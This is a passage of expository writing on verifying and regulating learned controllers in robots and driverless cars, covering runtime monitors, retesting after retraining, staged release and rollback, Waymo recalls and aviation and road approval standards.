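A monitor that works well makes it harder to measure how safe the policy is on its own. Once the monitor overrides the policy, testers cannot observe whether the policy would have braked a moment later or driven into the obstacle. If a robot approaches people 1,000 times, the monitor takes over in 40 of these approaches and no collision occurs, the policy alone might have collided in anywhere from 0 to 40 of them. The test therefore shows only that the policy's unaided collision rate is between 0 and 4 per cent, before allowing for chance.

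Engineers can narrow this range by recording both the command the policy requested and the one the machine carried out, then reconstructing each takeover in a simulator and letting the policy continue. If the policy collides in 4 of the 40 reconstructions, the estimated collision rate is 0.4 per cent, though its accuracy depends on how well the simulator reproduces what would have happened without the takeover. Where contact is harmless, as with a slow robot among foam obstacles, the team can check some of these predictions by switching the monitor off.

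Some safeguards leave no record of what the controller would have done without them. To see what the mask on the I-24 signs prevents, an engineer would have to store the policy's unmasked output for every speed limit, including the forbidden ones. A restriction on where a system operates keeps the controller from facing the situation at all. Waymo's cars now avoid fast roads when flooding is likely, so a year without another flooded car would be evidence that the restriction works, but it would be almost no evidence of how the software handles deep water. Waymo will need to test the final remedy separately before it can safely lift the restriction.

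### What an update does to earlier evidence

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in situations that the new training data did not contain, because the same weights affect many commands. For example, suppose a policy has a single weight w and brakes at w times the vehicle's speed. With w = 0.2, it brakes at 2 m/s² when the speed is 10 m/s. Retraining it to brake at 3 m/s² at that speed raises w to 0.3, which unintentionally increases braking at 20 m/s from 4 to 6 m/s². A large network has enough weights to treat the two speeds separately, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

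Waymo's school bus recall shows how an update may introduce a fault. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop or begin to stop, then drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall applies to software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The flood recall, by contrast, goes back to March 2022. A recall that begins with one release suggests that this release introduced the defect, whether through new weights or ordinary code.

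Waymo's repair for school bus violations may not have worked. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update them, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January, according to NTSB documents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo reported it complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but many school buses do not run in summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

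Repeating every test after every update would be safest but is rarely affordable. What has to be repeated depends on which premise of the earlier evidence the update changes:

| Change | Earlier evidence that still applies | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | proof of the monitor and backup controller | proofs about the policy, random scenarios, all past failures, a sample of real runs |
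| New monitor threshold | proofs about the policy's commands | takeovers, needless interventions, smallest distances |
| New sensor | proofs about commands, for readings within the same error bounds | sensor errors, delays, missed obstacles, a sample of real runs |
| New processor | the same, if rounding stays within the verified tolerance | delays under full load, agreement of commands with the old processor |
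| Larger operating region | results for the old region | everything in the added part |

After retraining, a mathematical comparison of the old and new policies can sometimes avoid the need to repeat tests. The methods that bound a network's commands can also bound how much two networks' commands differ anywhere in the operating region. Suppose this shows that the new policy's braking deceleration is never more than 0.3 m/s² below the old one's. On dry asphalt, its stopping distance from 15 m/s then rises from 16.4 m to at most 17.1 m, so any earlier result with more than 0.7 m to spare still holds. If the bound is too loose, the team has to run the tests again.

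Every round of repeated tests should include past failures, since an update can bring an old fault back. Fresh random scenarios are still needed, because engineers who keep adjusting a policy until it passes a fixed list of tests will eventually overfit it to that list.

### Silent running, staged release and rollback

The easiest way to test a new policy under real conditions is to run it alongside the old one, giving both the same sensor readings but sending only the old policy's commands to the machine. The team on I-24 did this before the launch. The log records how often the two policies' commands differ on real roads, including during sensor faults, with no risk from the new policy.

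Silent running becomes less informative as soon as the old and new policies disagree. If the old policy brakes 40 m from an obstacle and the new one would have waited until 25 m, the vehicle has already slowed by the 25 m point, so testers never see the new policy handle the situation its later braking would have created. Silent running is therefore good at finding single bad commands, such as braking for a shadow, but poor at finding errors that build up over several seconds. It also doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the new policy's actions.

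The next step is to give the new policy control of a few machines, then of more. Suppose 50 cars each drive 200 miles a day for ten days with the new policy. If a fault does not appear in those 100,000 miles, it probably occurs fewer than 30 times per million miles. A trial of this size would detect a policy that often brakes for shadows, but not one that crashes twice as often as a human driver. The stages should differ in conditions as well as in numbers, because a hundred cars in sunshine are no better than ten at revealing a fault that appears only in heavy rain. Before the release begins, it helps to write down which events will stop it, because there may be pressure to explain them away once they happen.

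A staged release also limits how many machines fail together. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars around San Francisco drove between cones into motorway lanes that were under construction. All seven ran the same kind of software, so a situation that misleads one car is likely to mislead another.

The record of that defect, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), shows a company widening and narrowing its operating region as evidence came in:

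| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | six cars pass ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts motorway driving until it has added operational measures |
| 18 May | seven cars enter closed lanes around San Francisco |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts motorway driving again, until it finds and addresses the causes |
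| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | motorway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | all driverless-capable vehicles have the new software |

The first measures concerned motorway closures, and the second group of cars failed differently, by driving between cones. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help. Even so, the problem returned or had never fully gone away. In November California barred Waymo from the state's motorways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped motorway driving throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then filed a further recall over closed lanes and had no finished remedy. Waymo had received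 no reports of collisions or injuries from these events. The restrictions took effect within days each time, but the evidence for lifting them in June turned out to be insufficient.

Rolling back to the previous version is fast, and that version's earlier test results still apply if the team has kept its weights, surrounding code and settings together. If the August release introduced the school-bus defect, Waymo could in principle have removed the defect by rolling back, but it would have lost any other improvements in that release. The flood defect was present in every version since 2022, so Waymo had no safe version to return to and could only restrict where and when the cars drove.

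### What approval processes ask for

The methods aviation authorities use to approve software before it flies are poorly suited to learned controllers. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) identifies three barriers: the rules call for comprehensive requirements, feasible verification methods are scarce, and the designs are not transparent. Freezing the weights removes the further objection that a system might change its behaviour in flight, but it does not remove these three barriers.

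A common check on conventional software is whether the tests have exercised every branch of the code, but a neural network can pass this check and still break a required limit. The small network from the discussion of proofs, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two units that can each be on or off. Testing x = 1 and x = −1 exercises both states of each unit, and both outputs satisfy the limit y ≤ 1.5, yet the network breaks the limit if the input reaches 2. A branch in ordinary code usually corresponds to a decision that someone made for a reason, whereas a network's behaviour depends on its weights, and exercising every branch shows little about them.

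In a 2022 proposal, Baheri and colleagues suggest assessing a learned system by three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. These mean, roughly, that the engineers have specified the right behaviour, that the system does what they specified, and that nothing else it does causes unacceptable harm. Engineers would search for failures in fast, crude simulators, then confirm them in slow, accurate ones. In flight, a monitor would predict where the aircraft could be up to about 20 seconds ahead. Computing these reachable sets on board takes too long, so engineers would calculate them beforehand and store them in tables.

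The **Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process** is a more specific proposal, which the US Army funded for use with weapons systems. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. Write the requirements.
2. Implement the learning algorithm and the simulator.
3. Define the reward, the costs and the safety requirements.
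4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the trained policies and qualify one for use.
7. Integrate it into the system and put it into service.

The team repeats the process for each candidate algorithm, and experience in service leads to new requirements. The hazard analysis adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method in which engineers draw a diagram of every controller in a system, with its commands and feedback, and then ask how each command could cause harm. A learned policy that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no internal controllers to draw, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divide its task into subtasks and analyse each one. They list the need to choose these subtasks by hand as a weakness.

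For each subtask, the analysis considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The robotaxi cases happen to supply an example of each:

| Unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | a car slows for floodwater but does not stop |
| Given in the wrong context | a test car brakes hard for debris that is not there |
| Given too early or too late | a car brakes hard only after entering the smoke |
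| Stopped too soon | a car halts for a school bus, then drives on while the lights still flash |

The team then tests the policy under deliberate disturbances: missing information, noise in sensor readings and commands, changes in the environment, and delayed inputs. In a demonstration with a navigating drone, the policy succeeded in every run under normal conditions, in 90 per cent of runs with a new type of obstacle, and in 55 per cent of runs in heavy wind. With both disturbances, the drone came closer to obstacles than the required minimum distance. After the team added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95 per cent.

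This shows why an approval process should require such tests, because the weakness didn't show up in normal conditions, where the drone scored perfectly. It doesn't show that the drone became safe. The presentation doesn't state the number of runs, and all the percentages are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 per condition. With 20 runs, the improvement would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the true success rate in wind could be as low as 75 per cent. The presentation also omits results for the other two conditions after retraining, although an update makes it necessary to repeat those tests. Finally, the team had anticipated wind as a hazard, so the result doesn't show how the drone would handle hazards they hadn't anticipated.

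Aviation has a published standard for runtime assurance, F3269, which covers aircraft functions too complex to verify by conventional means. ASTM International, a standards organisation, issued it in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

Road vehicles have voluntary standards of a different kind. Under UL 4600, a company sets out a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its automated product is acceptably safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. Its vocabulary includes "functional insufficiency", the term NHTSA used for cars that obstruct ambulances. The term also fits a car that detects floodwater and drives on. Neither standard sets a pass mark for a vehicle's behavior in smoke or on ice.

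In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after a defect appears. The recall filings on floods, smoke and construction zones all leave blank the field for the federal safety standard violated. Until the performance standards that NHTSA is developing take effect, regulators rely on other powers for much of their control. Zoox had to report the fire within days because it operates under a federal exemption programme, and California could use its licensing powers to stop Waymo's motorway driving.

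The company must also state on the form how the remedy differs from the recalled software and when it corrected the fault in production, but the form has no field for evidence that the remedy works. In the school bus case, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, but this was a year after the repair. The regulator could check sooner by requiring companies to list, with each safety-related update, the tests they repeated, the results and the conditions they could not test.
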